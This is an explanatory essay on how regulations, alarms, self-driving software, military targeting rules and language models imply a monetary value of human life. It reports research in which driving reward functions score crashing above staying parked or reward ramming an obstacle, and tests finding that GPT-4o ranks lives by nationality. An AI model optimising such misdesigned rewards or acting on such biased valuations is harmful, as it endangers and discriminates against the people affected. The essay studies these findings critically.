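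Morrall found the largest difference between rules against accidents and rules against cancer. Among final and proposed rules, the median cost per life saved was $500,000 for accident rules and $37.6 million for cancer rules, a 75-fold gap. Four NHTSA vehicle standards accounted for 4,030 of the 5,381 lives that the 26 final rules were expected to save each year. Morrall compared the rules' costs with what studies of the time found people were willing to pay for safety, and concluded that about half of the final rules were worth having.

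### Rules that never took effect

Heinzerling, a law professor at Georgetown University, has criticized both lists. Her most damaging objection is that many of the expensive measures never took effect. The most expensive item in the 1995 survey, at $99 billion per life-year, was a control on chloroform from paper mills that no agency had proposed. Graham nevertheless described it as an EPA standard that "imposes" this cost. Of the 90 environmental measures in the 1996 study, EPA had put only 11 into effect. Thirty-one of the 90 were bans on asbestos products, but EPA had never banned ten of those products, and a court overturned the bans on the other 21.

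A survey of options can include rules that were never adopted. They are a problem in the 1996 study if the authors treated them as current spending, because the study would then have reallocated money that nobody was spending. Tengs testified that the study assumed zero implementation for only 20 of the 185 measures. It must therefore have treated at least 59 environmental controls as partly or fully in place even though EPA had not required them. Tengs replied that, according to the experts, some firms might have adopted such controls voluntarily. In *Reply to Dr. Tengs' Response*, Heinzerling (2002) objects that firms rarely volunteer to spend millions of dollars per life saved, and that neither author had told her which controls they counted or to what extent.

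Heinzerling has the stronger argument, but the error probably didn't affect the total much. The 139 regulations together accounted for $4.11 billion of the $21.4 billion. If none of that money existed, the planner would have to give up the last and most expensive items on the optimal list. That $4.11 billion would buy about 7,000 life-years at $600,000 each, or about 41,000 at $100,000 each, so the loss would be about 1% to 6% of the 638,000 life-years gained.

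The error may matter more for another of Tengs's conclusions, that cost-effectiveness had no relationship to whether the government adopted a regulation. Morrall's data suggest otherwise, with a median cost per life saved of $2 million for final rules and $289 million for rejected ones. The economists George Van Houtven and Maureen Cropper reported in *When Is a Life Too Costly to Save*, for the magazine Resources, that EPA was more likely to choose a standard if it cost less or saved more lives. If Tengs and Graham's experts marked rejected controls as partly in place, that would have hidden such a pattern.

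The same caveat applies to the $2.8 million median for toxin control. It mostly covers ideas whose costs analysts estimated, many of which regulators rejected because they were so expensive, so it is a poor measure of what regulators actually required.

Heinzerling also noticed that the 1995 survey lists some measures more than once. It has two estimates for controlling arsenic from glass plants, $2.3 million and $51 million per life-year, and two for banning a type of foam insulation, $11,000 and $220,000. In both cases, analysts of the same measure disagreed by a factor of about 20, so a difference that large between two measures may reflect only who did the analysis. The gap between the medians for medicine and injury reduction is much smaller, so it isn't safe to draw conclusions from it.

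### Discounting and the benefits left out

Both lists discount future deaths, which makes cancer rules look more expensive because cancers often develop decades after exposure. At Morrall's rate of 10%, a death prevented 20 years from now counts as 0.15 of a death, so a rule that costs $1 million for each such death appears in the table at $6.7 million, or at $45 million if the delay is 40 years. Heinzerling argues that this is wrong in principle, because lives don't earn interest and someone who dies of cancer in 30 years loses a whole life, not the fraction that remains after discounting.

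Tengs defended discounting with an argument known as the Keeler-Cretin paradox. If money earns 5% a year and a future life counts as much as a present one, a sum that could save 100 people now could save about 200 in 15 years and even more after that, so it would always be better to wait. Heinzerling answers that saving lives may become more expensive, that nobody can go back and prevent today's pollution, and that no real regulator would keep the money in the bank forever. The first two replies are good reasons to act now in particular cases, but they don't establish that the right discount rate is zero. The third is an argument against letting such calculations decide policy.

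In *Why we should discount the views of those who discount discounting* (1999), Donohue takes a position between the two. He thinks Heinzerling could have made a strong case for a positive discount rate below 10%. By his account, Morrall judged about 22 of the 44 rules too expensive for the lives they saved. Heinzerling's corrections for unadopted rules and for Morrall's changes to agency estimates reduce this to 11. She gets down to two only by also dropping discounting. In *Rational Discounting for Regulatory Analysis*, Viscusi also finds that failing to discount leads to inconsistencies.

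The gap between safety and cancer rules depends heavily on the discount rate. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that safety rules prevent deaths immediately and cancer rules prevent them 20 years after the money is spent. Reducing the rate from 10% to 3% would shrink Morrall's 75-fold gap to about 20-fold, and reducing it to zero would shrink the gap to about 11-fold. If the delay were 40 years, the gap would be about fivefold at 3% and less than twofold at zero. Counting life-years instead of lives would widen the gap again, since cancer mostly kills older people. Heinzerling objects to life-years for this reason. Tengs replied that her method treats five extra years the same for a young person as for an old one, but as Heinzerling points out, the people with only five years to gain are mostly old or sick.

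Heinzerling's remaining objection concerns benefits other than longer lives. Toxic chemicals can damage the lungs, nerves and reproductive system without killing anyone, and they harm wildlife. Analysts often can't quantify any effect except cancer, so the 1995 survey leaves out the other benefits of pollution rules. Tengs answered that the survey leaves out benefits of other measures too. Seat belts also prevent injuries, and many medical treatments make patients feel better. That is true, but controls on industrial emissions may also do a good deal for rivers, which helmet laws don't. The omission probably favors medicine and safety over pollution control, though nobody in the exchange estimated by how much.

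Much of the spread remains after these corrections. Dropping the proposed and rejected rules from Morrall's list reduces the ratio between the most and least expensive from 720,000 to about 1,300. If every death prevented by the ban on DES lay 40 years in the future, removing the discounting would lower the ban's cost from $132 million to about $3 million per life saved, still about 30 times that of the steering-column rule. Analysts of a single measure can disagree by roughly 20 or 30 times, so on the least favorable assumptions even this comparison is uncertain. But safety rules, where discounting hardly matters, also differ widely. Morrall puts NHTSA's standard for side doors at $1.3 million per life saved, 13 times the figure for steering columns.

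### Newer figures

Nobody appears to have repeated the 1995 survey across medicine, safety and pollution, so the best broad data are three decades old. The lists of federal rules are only slightly more recent. In *Saving Lives*, Morrall (2003) extended his earlier list to 76 rules issued between 1967 and 2001. He still found wide differences in cost-effectiveness, with rules against accidents and heart disease doing better than rules against cancer. He attributed most of the specific criticism of his first list to "misrepresentations and mistakes". Around the same time, OMB published a table of cost per life-year for ten rules from 1995 to 2000, partly to illustrate the problems with such rankings.

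More recent work has concentrated on how much spending per life saved is too much. Poorer people tend to die younger, so a rule that makes people poorer can indirectly cause deaths. Broughel and Viscusi (2017), in *Death by Regulation*, updated an estimate of the cost per life saved at which a rule causes more deaths than it prevents. *The Mortality Cost of Expenditures* puts this cutoff at $108.5 million for 2019, with a range from $83.1 million to $133.8 million. Adjusted for consumer prices, $108.5 million is about $44 million in 1984 dollars. Five of Morrall's 26 final rules cost more than that per life saved, including the workplace standards for arsenic and coke ovens. All five are cancer rules, however, so Morrall's 10% discount rate may have pushed some of them above the cutoff.

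### Why a rule can cost so much per life

Morrall thought the gap between safety and cancer rules came largely from the statutes. Congress told the safety agencies to issue "reasonable" or "practicable" rules, while many health laws demanded absolute or nearly absolute protection. An official applying such a health law might have to impose a rule she thought was a poor use of money. *Regulation of Health, Safety, and Environmental Risks* (Viscusi, 2006) also traces high costs per life saved to restrictive mandates from legislators.

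Other high figures come from mistaken forecasts. Morrall believed that agencies routinely overstate cancer risk, which would make the true cost per life saved higher than they expected when they chose the rule. Heinzerling expects errors in the other direction, because companies often find cheaper ways to comply once a rule is in force. In either case, regulators acted on the forecast, so the final cost is poor evidence of what they were willing to pay.

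Inferring a regulator's valuation of life from a rule's average cost per life saved can also give a figure that is too low. OSHA proposed a rule to prevent grain-dust explosions, at an average of $2.8 million per life saved. Most of the lives saved would be at large export elevators, but most of the costs would fall on small country ones. OSHA was therefore willing to spend much more than $2.8 million for each additional life saved by including the small elevators.

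Researchers have looked for a spending limit in patterns of decisions rather than single rules. ACUS describes a study of carcinogen rules at four agencies that found regulators acted vigorously when they could protect lives for less than $2 million each, but not when the cost was much higher.

A change in the law can move a limit of this kind even if regulators don't change their minds about what a life is worth. Reason's *The Price of Life* (1994) reports Cropper and Van Houtven's estimates for toxic air pollutants such as benzene and vinyl chloride. Before 1987, EPA regulated these pollutants only when the risk to exposed people was fairly high, and its rules cost $15 million per life saved. A court decision then required tighter controls, and the cost rose to $194 million per cancer case avoided. Since not every cancer is fatal, the cost per life saved must have been even higher, which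 means it rose at least about thirteenfold.

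## How vehicles, alarms and targeting systems come to contain a value of life

Regulators usually publish an analysis from which outsiders can work out what they were willing to spend to save a life, but engineers who build alarms or driving systems rarely do. A value of life can get into their software when they copy an official figure, train the system on past human decisions, follow a technical standard that already contains a trade-off, or adjust numerical weights until the system performs well. Officials may also ask an AI model to draft a rule. Nobody seems to have surveyed deployed systems across sectors to see how common each of these is. The closest work is two reviews of research code for self-driving cars, so the evidence on commercial and military products comes mostly from patents, official statements and press reports.

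### From an alarm threshold to a value of life

The earlier example of a hospital alarm leads to a general formula. Suppose the alarm estimates the probability *p* that a patient is deteriorating. A response costs *c*, and if the patient really is deteriorating, it cuts the risk of death by *d*. Each response therefore prevents *p × d* deaths on average. If *V* is the value of preventing one death, the response is worth making when *p × d × V* is at least *c*. At the threshold where the alarm begins to sound, the two sides are equal, which gives

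V = c / (p × d)

Suppose responding to an alarm costs $500 and, if the emergency is real, lowers the risk of death by ten percentage points. An alarm set to sound when the probability of an emergency reaches 2% implies a value of $500 ÷ (0.02 × 0.1), or $250,000 per life. Lowering the threshold to 0.05% raises the implied value to $10 million. The first value is less than 2% of what the US health department uses in its own analyses. A programmer could switch between the two values by changing only the threshold.

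The hospital may still have a good reason to choose 2%. Of the patients right at that threshold, 49 out of 50 are not deteriorating, compared with 1,999 out of 2,000 at a threshold of 0.05%. Nurses who answer that many false alarms may start to ignore them, which would reduce *d* for every patient.

The formula needs true probabilities, and software doesn't always supply them. If patients whom the alarm rates at 2% actually have a 0.5% chance of deteriorating, the implied value is $1 million, not $250,000. The other two quantities vary between hospitals. In a second hospital, where a response costs $100 and cuts the risk by 0.2, the same alarm with the same 2% threshold implies only $25,000 per life. The same code can therefore imply values that differ by a factor of ten.

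As with the grain-dust rule, the average cost per life saved understates the value placed on a life. If the patients who set off the alarm have an average probability of 10%, the hospital spends $50,000 per life saved, although it is willing to spend $250,000 per life saved on the least likely cases. If responses also prevent injuries, part of the $500 pays for that, so the hospital values a life at less than the formula suggests.

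### Minutes against deaths on the road

Driving more safely often takes longer. If a maneuver saves time worth *t*, and *r* is the highest added risk of killing someone at which the car will still make it, the car's behavior implies a value of *t / r* per life.

*Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (Goodall, 2016) quotes two figures that the US Department of Transportation recommended in 2015: $9.4 million for preventing a death and $13.30 for an hour of one person's travel time. At these rates, a minute of travel time is worth about 22 cents, and one death is equivalent to about 707,000 hours of travel, or 81 years. A car with one passenger that applied both figures would accept up to about a 1 in 42 million chance of a death to save a minute. Accepting a 1 in a million chance would imply a value of about $222,000 per life, and refusing a 1 in a billion chance would imply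 at least $222 million.

Goodall, an engineer at a Virginia state transportation research center, thinks public debate has focused too much on cars that must choose whom to kill. Most of a car's ethically important choices are small, such as where to drive within a lane, how closely to follow, and how much room to leave a pedestrian. Any imbalance in risk that engineers program into those choices leads to real crashes over enough miles.

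He gives an example from a Google patent. A self-driving car has stopped behind a large truck that blocks its view of a traffic light. The car would have a better view from the left lane, but moving there carries some risk. The patent assigns each bad event a magnitude and multiplies it by the event's probability to get a penalty. The table lists six of the patent's seven events.

| Bad event | Magnitude | Probability | Penalty |
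|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting a pedestrian who runs into the road | 100,000 | 0.001% | 1 |
| Being hit by an oncoming vehicle | 20,000 | 0.01% | 2 |
| Being hit from behind in the left lane | 10,000 | 0.03% | 3 |
| Being hit by the large truck | 5,000 | 0.01% | 0.5 |
| Interfering with a planned right turn | 50 | 100% | 50 |
| Losing the view from a camera | 10 | 10% | 1 |

The magnitudes have no unit, but their ratios imply how much of one harm is equivalent to another. In the patent's example, hitting a pedestrian is 2,000 times as bad as interfering with a right turn. If the interference delays one passenger by five minutes, worth $1.11 at the 2015 rate, the implied cost of hitting a pedestrian is about $2,200. An hour's delay would raise it to only $26,600. Goodall cautions that the patent's magnitudes are just examples and may not resemble any in use.

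Waymo, the self-driving car company that grew out of Google, later obtained a patent with the same title, *Consideration of risks in active sensing for an autonomous vehicle* (Teller and Lombrozo, 2022). The patents show that engineers have designed cars to weigh a better view against the risk of a crash. They don't show whether Waymo's cars do this or, if so, what numbers they use.

In another patent that Goodall discusses, a car driving between a large truck and a small car moves slightly toward the small car, presumably because hitting it would do less harm overall. Over millions of miles, truck drivers would have slightly fewer crashes and small-car drivers slightly more, although nobody asked the small-car drivers to accept the extra risk.

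### Weights tuned until the car drives well

Engineers can also set such weights with no value of life in mind. *EPSILON* (2021) describes a driving planner that adds up weighted costs for efficiency, safety and navigation. It marks any simulated trajectory that ends in a collision as failed and gives it "a great cost". The ratio between that cost and the cost of a slower trip implies a value for avoiding a collision, even if no one has calculated it.

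The best evidence on such numbers comes from *reinforcement learning*, in which software learns by trial and error to maximize a score. A *reward function* defines the score, for example by adding points for progress and subtracting them for crashes. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and examined ten closely. For nine of the ten, they could estimate the total score for a trip.

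The first comparison was between a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination and a car that stays parked. Almost anyone would prefer the parked car, but seven of the nine reward functions gave the car that crashes a higher score.

To examine the other two, the researchers used *indifference points*. They looked for the probability of success, *p*, at which attempting the trip scores the same on average as staying parked:

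G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

Here *G* is the total score for a trip. Suppose a successful trip scores 100, staying parked scores 0 and a crash scores −900. The two sides are equal when *p* is 0.9, or nine successful trips for each crash. If each trip is 10 km long and crashes happen halfway, this works out to one crash every 95 km. Under this reward function, a car that crashed every 100 km would score better by driving than by staying parked. To move the break-even point to one crash per million kilometers, the designer would have to raise the penalty from 900 to about 10 million.

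None of the nine reward functions required safer driving than that of a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17. Knox and colleagues roughly estimated that driver's crash rate by multiplying the rate for the age group by 37. Even under the strictest reward function, a car could crash about 2,000 times as often as that driver and still be rated acceptable. One of the nine came from work on a racing video game, which they say should not be judged by real-world standards.

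These findings are about research code published between 2017 and 2020 and don't show how safe today's cars are. A reward function defines what the software is trained to maximize, and a well-trained car may crash far less often than its reward function would allow. The results also cover collisions of all kinds, so converting them into a value of life would require knowing how many collisions are fatal and how much money a point is worth.

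The low penalties come from the way the software is trained. All eight research teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted their reward functions by trial and error until the software learned to drive acceptably. If the penalty for a crash is too high, software that can't yet drive well learns to stay parked, so a low penalty helps it get started. Knox and colleagues suggest beginning with a small penalty and raising it to its proper level as the driving improves. Without that increase, the penalty chosen for early training still sets the system's trade-off between progress and safety.

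In *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner found that researchers were still setting these penalties by hand. The simplest version they describe is a fixed penalty for any collision, whether a low-speed scrape or hitting a pedestrian at high speed. Some researchers have improved on this by varying the penalty with the type of road user or the speed. One formula squares the speed, adds 0.5, and multiplies the penalty by the result. If speed is in meters per second, a crash at 15 m/s carries about 50 times the penalty of a crash at 2 m/s.

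The review also describes how a car stuck behind an obstacle can score better by crashing into it. If the car loses one point for each second of waiting and 100 points for a crash, crashing gives the higher score whenever the wait would last more than 100 seconds. Like the earlier review, this one covers published research and not the software in commercial cars.

### A fixed price and a set of ethical principles

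Knox and colleagues suggest that designers express every outcome in dollars instead of tuning weights by hand. Designers would price the risk of death using the official value of a statistical life, which the Department of Transportation put at $11.6 million in 2020. Knox and colleagues knew of no driving system that used money as its objective, so copying an official figure into a car is well documented only as a proposal.

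The official value of a life holds only for small risks, so a figure copied into a car's software would be much better suited to choosing a following distance than to deciding what to do when someone is standing in front of the car. Goodall proposes that the value of a life should rise steeply as death becomes more likely.

In *Don't Get Yourself into Trouble! Risk-aware Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles*, Mokhtari and Wagner (2021) built a planner with a fixed loss of $10 million per life. They took the figure, which is close to the official ones, from recommended insurance coverage for company vehicles. For each second of a simulated trip, the planner multiplies the number of pedestrians within 20 meters by $10 million and by the probability of an accident, then adds up the results. Ten pedestrians and a one-in-a-million chance of an accident give a risk of $100, which assumes the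 accident would kill all ten. They chose the probabilities arbitrarily because they had no suitable accident data.

The $10 million value of life does not affect this planner's choices, because it multiplies every option by the same amount. A value of $1 or $1 billion would produce the same choice of route, day or time, as Mokhtari and Wagner acknowledge. Because the planner considers only pedestrians' lives, it would accept any delay for the smallest reduction in risk, which implies an unlimited value of life compared with time. The $10 million would affect its choices only if someone also assigned a dollar value to time.

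Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, put no price on a life and concentrated on how a car should share risk among people. Their planner considers many possible paths and estimates the risk to each road user as the probability of a collision times the harm it would do, on a scale from 0 to 1. It then applies five principles:

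- Keep the average risk low.
- Keep the differences in risk between people small.
- Avoid the worst possible harm, even if it is unlikely.
- Give less weight to risks that people have brought on themselves, for example by breaking traffic rules.
- Reject any path above a maximum acceptable risk if there is an alternative.

Two of these principles, lowering the average risk and equalizing risk between people, can conflict. Suppose one path exposes a pedestrian to a risk of 4 in a million and the passenger to none, and another exposes each of them to 3 in a million. The first path has the lower average, 2 compared with 3, but the difference between the two people is 4, compared with 0 on the second. If the planner weights these two principles equally and ignores the rest, the first path scores 2 + 4 = 6 and the second 3 + 0 = 3. The planner takes the path with the lower score, which is the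 second, although its total risk is 50% higher.

Geisslinger and colleagues ran the planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios with equal weights on the principles, leaving out responsibility because the simulated road users didn't react to the car. They compared it with a selfish planner that considered only the car's own risk. The ethical planner produced much lower peak risks for other road users, particularly pedestrians and cyclists, with similar risks for the car. But the simulated accidents caused similar harm to people outside the car under both planners, which the researchers attribute partly to the small number of accidents.

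This planner still contains a trade-off between lives and time. On ordinary paths it adds up weighted costs for risk, mobility and comfort, so the weights determine how much delay it accepts to avoid a given harm. Unlike the $10 million planner, it has no single value per life, because the value depends on who bears the risk. The researchers left the weights and the maximum acceptable risk open, and think society should settle them.

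### Speed limits and safety standards

Geisslinger and colleagues point out that governments already set acceptable levels of risk implicitly, through speed limits and rules on following distances. Engineers who program a car to obey a speed limit adopt whatever trade-off the limit contains.

Suppose an authority could lower the limit on a 10 km road from 60 to 50 km/h. Each trip would take two minutes longer, which costs about 44 cents per person at the 2015 rate. If the lower limit prevented one death in every 20 million such trips, it would cost about $8.9 million per life saved. An authority that considered only time and deaths and kept the higher limit would be valuing a life at less than $8.9 million. The limit is public record, but inferring the value requires an estimate of how many deaths the lower limit would prevent.

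Standards written for automated vehicles give engineers less guidance. Geisslinger and colleagues quote a United Nations framework under which an automated vehicle "shall not cause any non-tolerable risk", which leaves others to decide what is tolerable. Abouelazm and colleagues found no existing industry standard that defines safety in a way that designers of reward functions could use. The US vehicle safety regulator plans to ask for public comment on how to assess automated driving systems. Until regulators set a number for tolerable risk, each manufacturer has to choose its own.

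### Learning from past decisions

Software can also acquire a value of life by imitating people's decisions. An alarm trained on which patients later died learns to estimate the probability of death, and somebody still has to choose the threshold at which it sounds. If engineers instead train it on when doctors called the emergency team, it learns the doctors' threshold as well. It may also learn to call less often at night if the team was short of staff on the nights in the data.

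Similar methods exist for driving. Knox and colleagues describe techniques that infer a reward function from human demonstrations or from people's choices between pairs of trips. They warn that there is no apparent way to check the result without already knowing the correct reward function. The techniques are well documented, but we can only infer that a particular alarm or car on the market has absorbed its teachers' valuation of life. Testing this would require measuring the point at which the system acts and applying the threshold formula. Language models also show exchange rates between lives that nobody seems to have chosen, though these are harder to trace to particular past decisions.

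The International Committee of the Red Cross has raised the same concern about war. In a 2024 report quoted in *Proportionality under Pressure* (Dorsey, 2025), it warned that if militaries train algorithms on overly permissive targeting rules, civilians will die faster and in larger numbers. The warning includes no example of a system trained this way.

### Casualty cut-offs in military targeting

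Military commanders weigh civilian lives against military aims, and for years the United States used explicit numbers to manage this tradeoff. A *non-combatant casualty cut-off value*, or NCV, was the number of expected civilian deaths above which a commander needed permission from someone more senior. According to the trade publication Defense Daily, that could be a higher commander, the defense secretary or even the president. The laws of war prohibit attacks expected to cause civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the military advantage, but they don't set a number.

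Peter Gersten, a retired Air Force colonel, traced the practice of limiting expected civilian deaths per strike to October 7, 2001, when an American drone found the Taliban leader Mullah Omar in Kandahar. A military lawyer stopped the strike because nobody could prove that the four people around Omar weren't civilians. Some months later, US Central Command held a conference to set limits in advance, so that commanders could act without such arguments. The limit was 30 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Gersten recalled that it later varied with the target, from 30 for Osama bin Laden to typically zero for a low-level commander. For much of the Obama administration it was zero for most targets, until the military relaxed its rules at the end of 2016.

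The cut-off determined who had to decide whether to strike, so a cut-off of 30 didn't mean that the United States considered killing one man worth 30 civilian deaths. Commanders could still accept civilian deaths when the cut-off was zero. Gersten described waking General Lloyd Austin, then head of Central Command, to ask for a value of 15, and said Austin told him every time to do what he thought best. To infer how many civilian deaths commanders would actually accept to kill a target, a researcher would need records of the strikes they approved and the ones they refused.

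The effect of a cut-off also depends on the accuracy of the death estimates that commanders compare with it. The Pentagon partly automates these estimates with a program called the Digital Imagery Exploitation Engine. If the estimates were half the true number of deaths, a cut-off of 10 would allow strikes that killed 20 people. Marc Garlasco, who worked on targeting for the 2003 invasion and later investigated strikes for the United Nations, told Defense Daily that the military doesn't check its predictions against actual deaths, and that his own team had relied on old census figures. In March 2017, an American strike on two snipers in Mosul set off explosives in the building and killed more than 100 civilians. The general who approved the strike didn't know the civilians were inside, so a lower cut-off wouldn't have protected them.

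The Pentagon removed the cut-offs from its doctrine in 2018. A spokesman said the department "did not find them to be either effective or useful". Some people who work to reduce civilian harm regretted the change. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch said having a number forces commanders to discuss how many civilian deaths are acceptable, and Chris Woods of the monitoring group Airwars said lower cut-offs led to fewer deaths. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, argued that a cut-off of zero goes far beyond what the law requires and can backfire by prolonging a war and giving the enemy more time to commit atrocities.

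Dorsey objects to the cut-offs for a different reason. The law requires commanders to judge each attack in its context, and a fixed number encourages them to treat that judgment as arithmetic. She expects AI to make this worse, because a commander who sees a computer's casualty estimate first may stay close to it even when new information suggests a different figure, and because software can propose so many targets that staff skip the steps meant to verify them. Abolishing the cut-off deals with part of this objection. But commanders still approve strikes that they expect to kill civilians, and without a stated number it is harder for outsiders to see how they weigh those deaths against military gain.

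The most widely discussed recent figures come from Gaza, and the facts are in dispute. In April 2024, *+972 Magazine* published an account of an Israeli system called Lavender. According to Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, the system reportedly rated most residents of Gaza from 1 to 100 and proposed anyone above a set threshold as a target, and a human operator then checked only that the person was male. The magazine quoted an operator, in a passage that Dorsey reproduces, as saying that the military needed no special permission to bomb anyone who had worn a Hamas uniform in the past year or two, even if the strike killed 20 civilians.

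Israel disputes this account. Wolf reports that Israel responded to media coverage by pointing to the wider targeting process, in which it says staff verify targets just as they would without AI. Wolf uses the magazine's account as an illustration and doesn't assume that the military used the systems as described.

If the account is accurate, the process contained two exchange rates: the allowance of 20 bystanders and the rating threshold. The threshold counts as one because some of the people above it would be civilians whom the system had mistaken for fighters. Suppose, for illustration, that a person right at the threshold has a 90% chance of being a fighter. The military would then be accepting one misidentified civilian for every nine fighters, besides any bystanders. At 80%, it would be one for every four. Raising the threshold would protect more civilians but, as Wolf notes of stricter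 standards in general, let more fighters escape. Officers, not the software, presumably set both numbers.

### Rules drafted with AI

Regulators could also introduce a new value of life by using AI to write their rules. In January 2026, ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini. The department had demonstrated the method to more than 100 employees the month before. One attendee recalled the presenter saying that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing regulations, with staff doing the rest. The presenter asked the audience for a topic and produced something that looked like a proposed rule, though one employee recalled that it lacked the text that would become law.

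According to meeting notes, Gregory Zerzan, the department's top lawyer, said that a draft shouldn't take more than 20 minutes and that a rule could be ready for White House review in 30 days. "We want good enough," he said. A staff member told ProPublica that the department had already used AI to draft an unpublished Federal Aviation Administration rule. Mike Horton, the department's former acting chief AI officer, compared the plan to draft rules with AI to having a high-school intern write them. The department had also lost almost 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since Trump returned to office, including more than 100 lawyers, so fewer experts were available to check the drafts.

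The Department of Transportation's own value of a statistical life is the most obvious one for Gemini to use, but a language model could easily use an outdated figure. The department's guidance gave $9.4 million in 2015, $11.6 million in 2020 and $14.2 million in 2025, and all three figures are publicly available. A draft that compared current costs with benefits at $9.4 million per life would put the value of preventing deaths about a third too low. ProPublica doesn't report that this has happened, or that Gemini has chosen a value of life in any rule.

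A value of life that enters through the content of a rule is harder to notice than a wrong figure, which a reviewer can catch fairly easily. Someone has to decide how strict a brake standard should be, which vehicles to exempt and how long companies have to comply, and each choice trades deaths against costs. If a model proposes one version and a hurried official accepts it, the rule will imply a value of life that nobody deliberately chose. Jones and Ünel, in *Do Large Language Models Dream of the Administrative Procedure Act?*, list suggesting regulatory standards among the tasks that agencies may give to AI, and warn that the gain in efficiency may come with less transparency. Another post on Notice & Comment, a blog about administrative law, describes a hypothetical model that picks the problem, chooses the rule, justifies it and answers public comments while officials barely review the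 result, though nobody has shown that an agency works this way.

Agencies must be able to give reasons for their rules, which may limit how much they leave to a model. Newhouse (2026), in *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, reports growing concern that AI could make agency decisions harder to explain and defend. Former federal officials warn that courts may overturn rules associated with the technology, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026). In a memo for the advocacy group Public Citizen, Skerry (2026) states that the administration already uses AI in rulemaking and argues that the government shouldn't use it there at all. A less drastic remedy would be for agencies to disclose which options a model proposed and which ones officials considered, so that outsiders could calculate the cost per life saved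 of the rejected options.

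## How language models value lives when they are tested

Researchers have to infer how a language model values a life from its answers, because no line of its code contains that value. In most published tests, they make the model choose between pairs of outcomes thousands of times, then calculate which exchange rates would explain its choices.

### From forced choices to an exchange rate

The best-known method comes from *Utility Engineering*, by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety and two American universities. They gave a model short descriptions of two outcomes and asked which "implied state of the world" it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked each question several times with the outcomes in both orders, since many models favor either the first or the second option, and recorded how often the model picked each outcome.

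They then gave each outcome a *utility*, a number for how strongly the model favors it. They assumed that this number varies from one answer to the next along a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The probability that the model picks outcome *x* over outcome *y* is then

P(x over y) = Φ( (μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²) )

The function Φ turns a distance into a probability, with Φ(0) equal to 50% and Φ(1) equal to about 84%. A computer searches for the values of μ and σ that best reproduce the recorded choices.

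To get exchange rates, the researchers used outcomes that were quantities, such as *N* people from a given country saved from a terminal illness. For each country they fitted a curve to the utilities:

U(N) = a ln N + b

Suppose the curve for country X is 0.5 ln N + 1.0 and the curve for country Y is 0.5 ln N + 0.3. Since ln 1 is zero, one life saved in X has a utility of 1.0. To reach 1.0 in Y, 0.5 ln N must equal 0.7, so N is e^1.4, or about four. The model's answers therefore imply that about four lives in Y are worth one in X. If σ is 0.5 for both outcomes, the first formula gives an 84% chance that the model picks one life in X over one life in Y. The model would therefore still pick the life in Y about one time in six, despite the four-to-one exchange rate.

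Because of the logarithm, these rates are sensitive to how much the model's answers depend on the number of people saved. If *a* were 0.1 instead of 0.5, the same gap of 0.7 would give a rate of about 1,100 to one. A model whose answers barely depend on that number can therefore seem to value some people far more than others. One bar in the paper's chart of exchange rates between named individuals is labelled 6.4 × 10²¹, a ratio that nobody could check with a direct question.

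The curve also differs from the VSL that regulators use, under which preventing 100 deaths is worth ten times as much as preventing ten. On a logarithmic curve, going from ten lives to 100 adds only as much utility as going from one to ten. If two countries' curves have different slopes, the exchange rate between them depends on the number of lives. With a slope of 0.4 for country Y, one life in X would equal about six in Y, but 100 lives in X would equal about 1,800 in Y.

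### National differences and convergence

For GPT-4o, this method gives the rate mentioned earlier of about ten American lives to one Japanese life. The model's answers put Nigerian lives highest, followed by Pakistani, Indian, Brazilian and Chinese lives. Japanese lives are in the middle, with Italian, French, German, British and American lives below them. This is roughly the reverse of a ranking by income, whereas a VSL scaled to national income would be highest in the richest countries.

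These answers were largely consistent. Mazeika and colleagues tested 23 models on 500 outcomes of many kinds and looked for cycles, in which a model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z*, and *z* to *x*. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle. The utilities also became more alike as models became more capable, even when different companies had built them. The researchers suspect that this convergence comes from overlapping training data.

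The comparison that found convergence covered all 500 outcomes together, which ranged from receiving a ceramic coffee mug to the discovery of a new particle. Two models can agree on nearly all of these rankings and still differ fivefold on how many lives in one country equal one in another. If the convergence does extend to exchange rates between lives, two hospitals that buy models from different companies might get similar values, and any bias would appear in both.

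### Disputes over the wording

Critics soon questioned how the models had understood the prompt. It presents the two options as "observations about the state of the world", with no indication that the model's answer will cause either of them. One critic asked GPT-4o mini, a smaller model, to choose between saving a stranger from a terminal illness and receiving $30 itself. With the options in one order, the model chose the money 68% of the time and explained that it was a tangible benefit. It gave no sign that it assumed the stranger would die as a result. With the order reversed, it almost always chose to save the stranger. Mazeika couldn't reproduce the preference for money, and replied that sums of money were near the bottom of the full rankings anyway.

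The critic argued more generally that the model may be comparing two pieces of news. Hearing that an American has recovered from malaria might be bad news, because it suggests an outbreak in a country where malaria is rare. In Nigeria, where malaria is common, only the recovery would be news. A model could therefore rank the Nigerian recovery higher without valuing Nigerians more. Mazeika answered that the experiment mentioned only "terminal illness", which exists everywhere, so learning of a few more cases would reveal little.

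The critic then reworded the prompt so that each option stated who would be saved and who would die. For example, 600 people of one religion would survive and 500 of another would die, or the reverse. With this wording, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini showed much weaker preferences between nationalities and between religions, though the exchange rates were still not exactly 1. Mazeika replied that some change was expected because the new wording described different states of the world, and that several other rewordings had made little difference. Mazeika also wrote that letting models reason before they answered brought the rates much closer to 1.

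The reworded prompt is closer to a real decision about whom to save, so the ten-to-one rate is poor evidence of how GPT-4o would allocate treatment. It is better evidence that the model's immediate answers rank nationalities in some order. That could still matter, because a designer may turn reasoning off to get faster responses.

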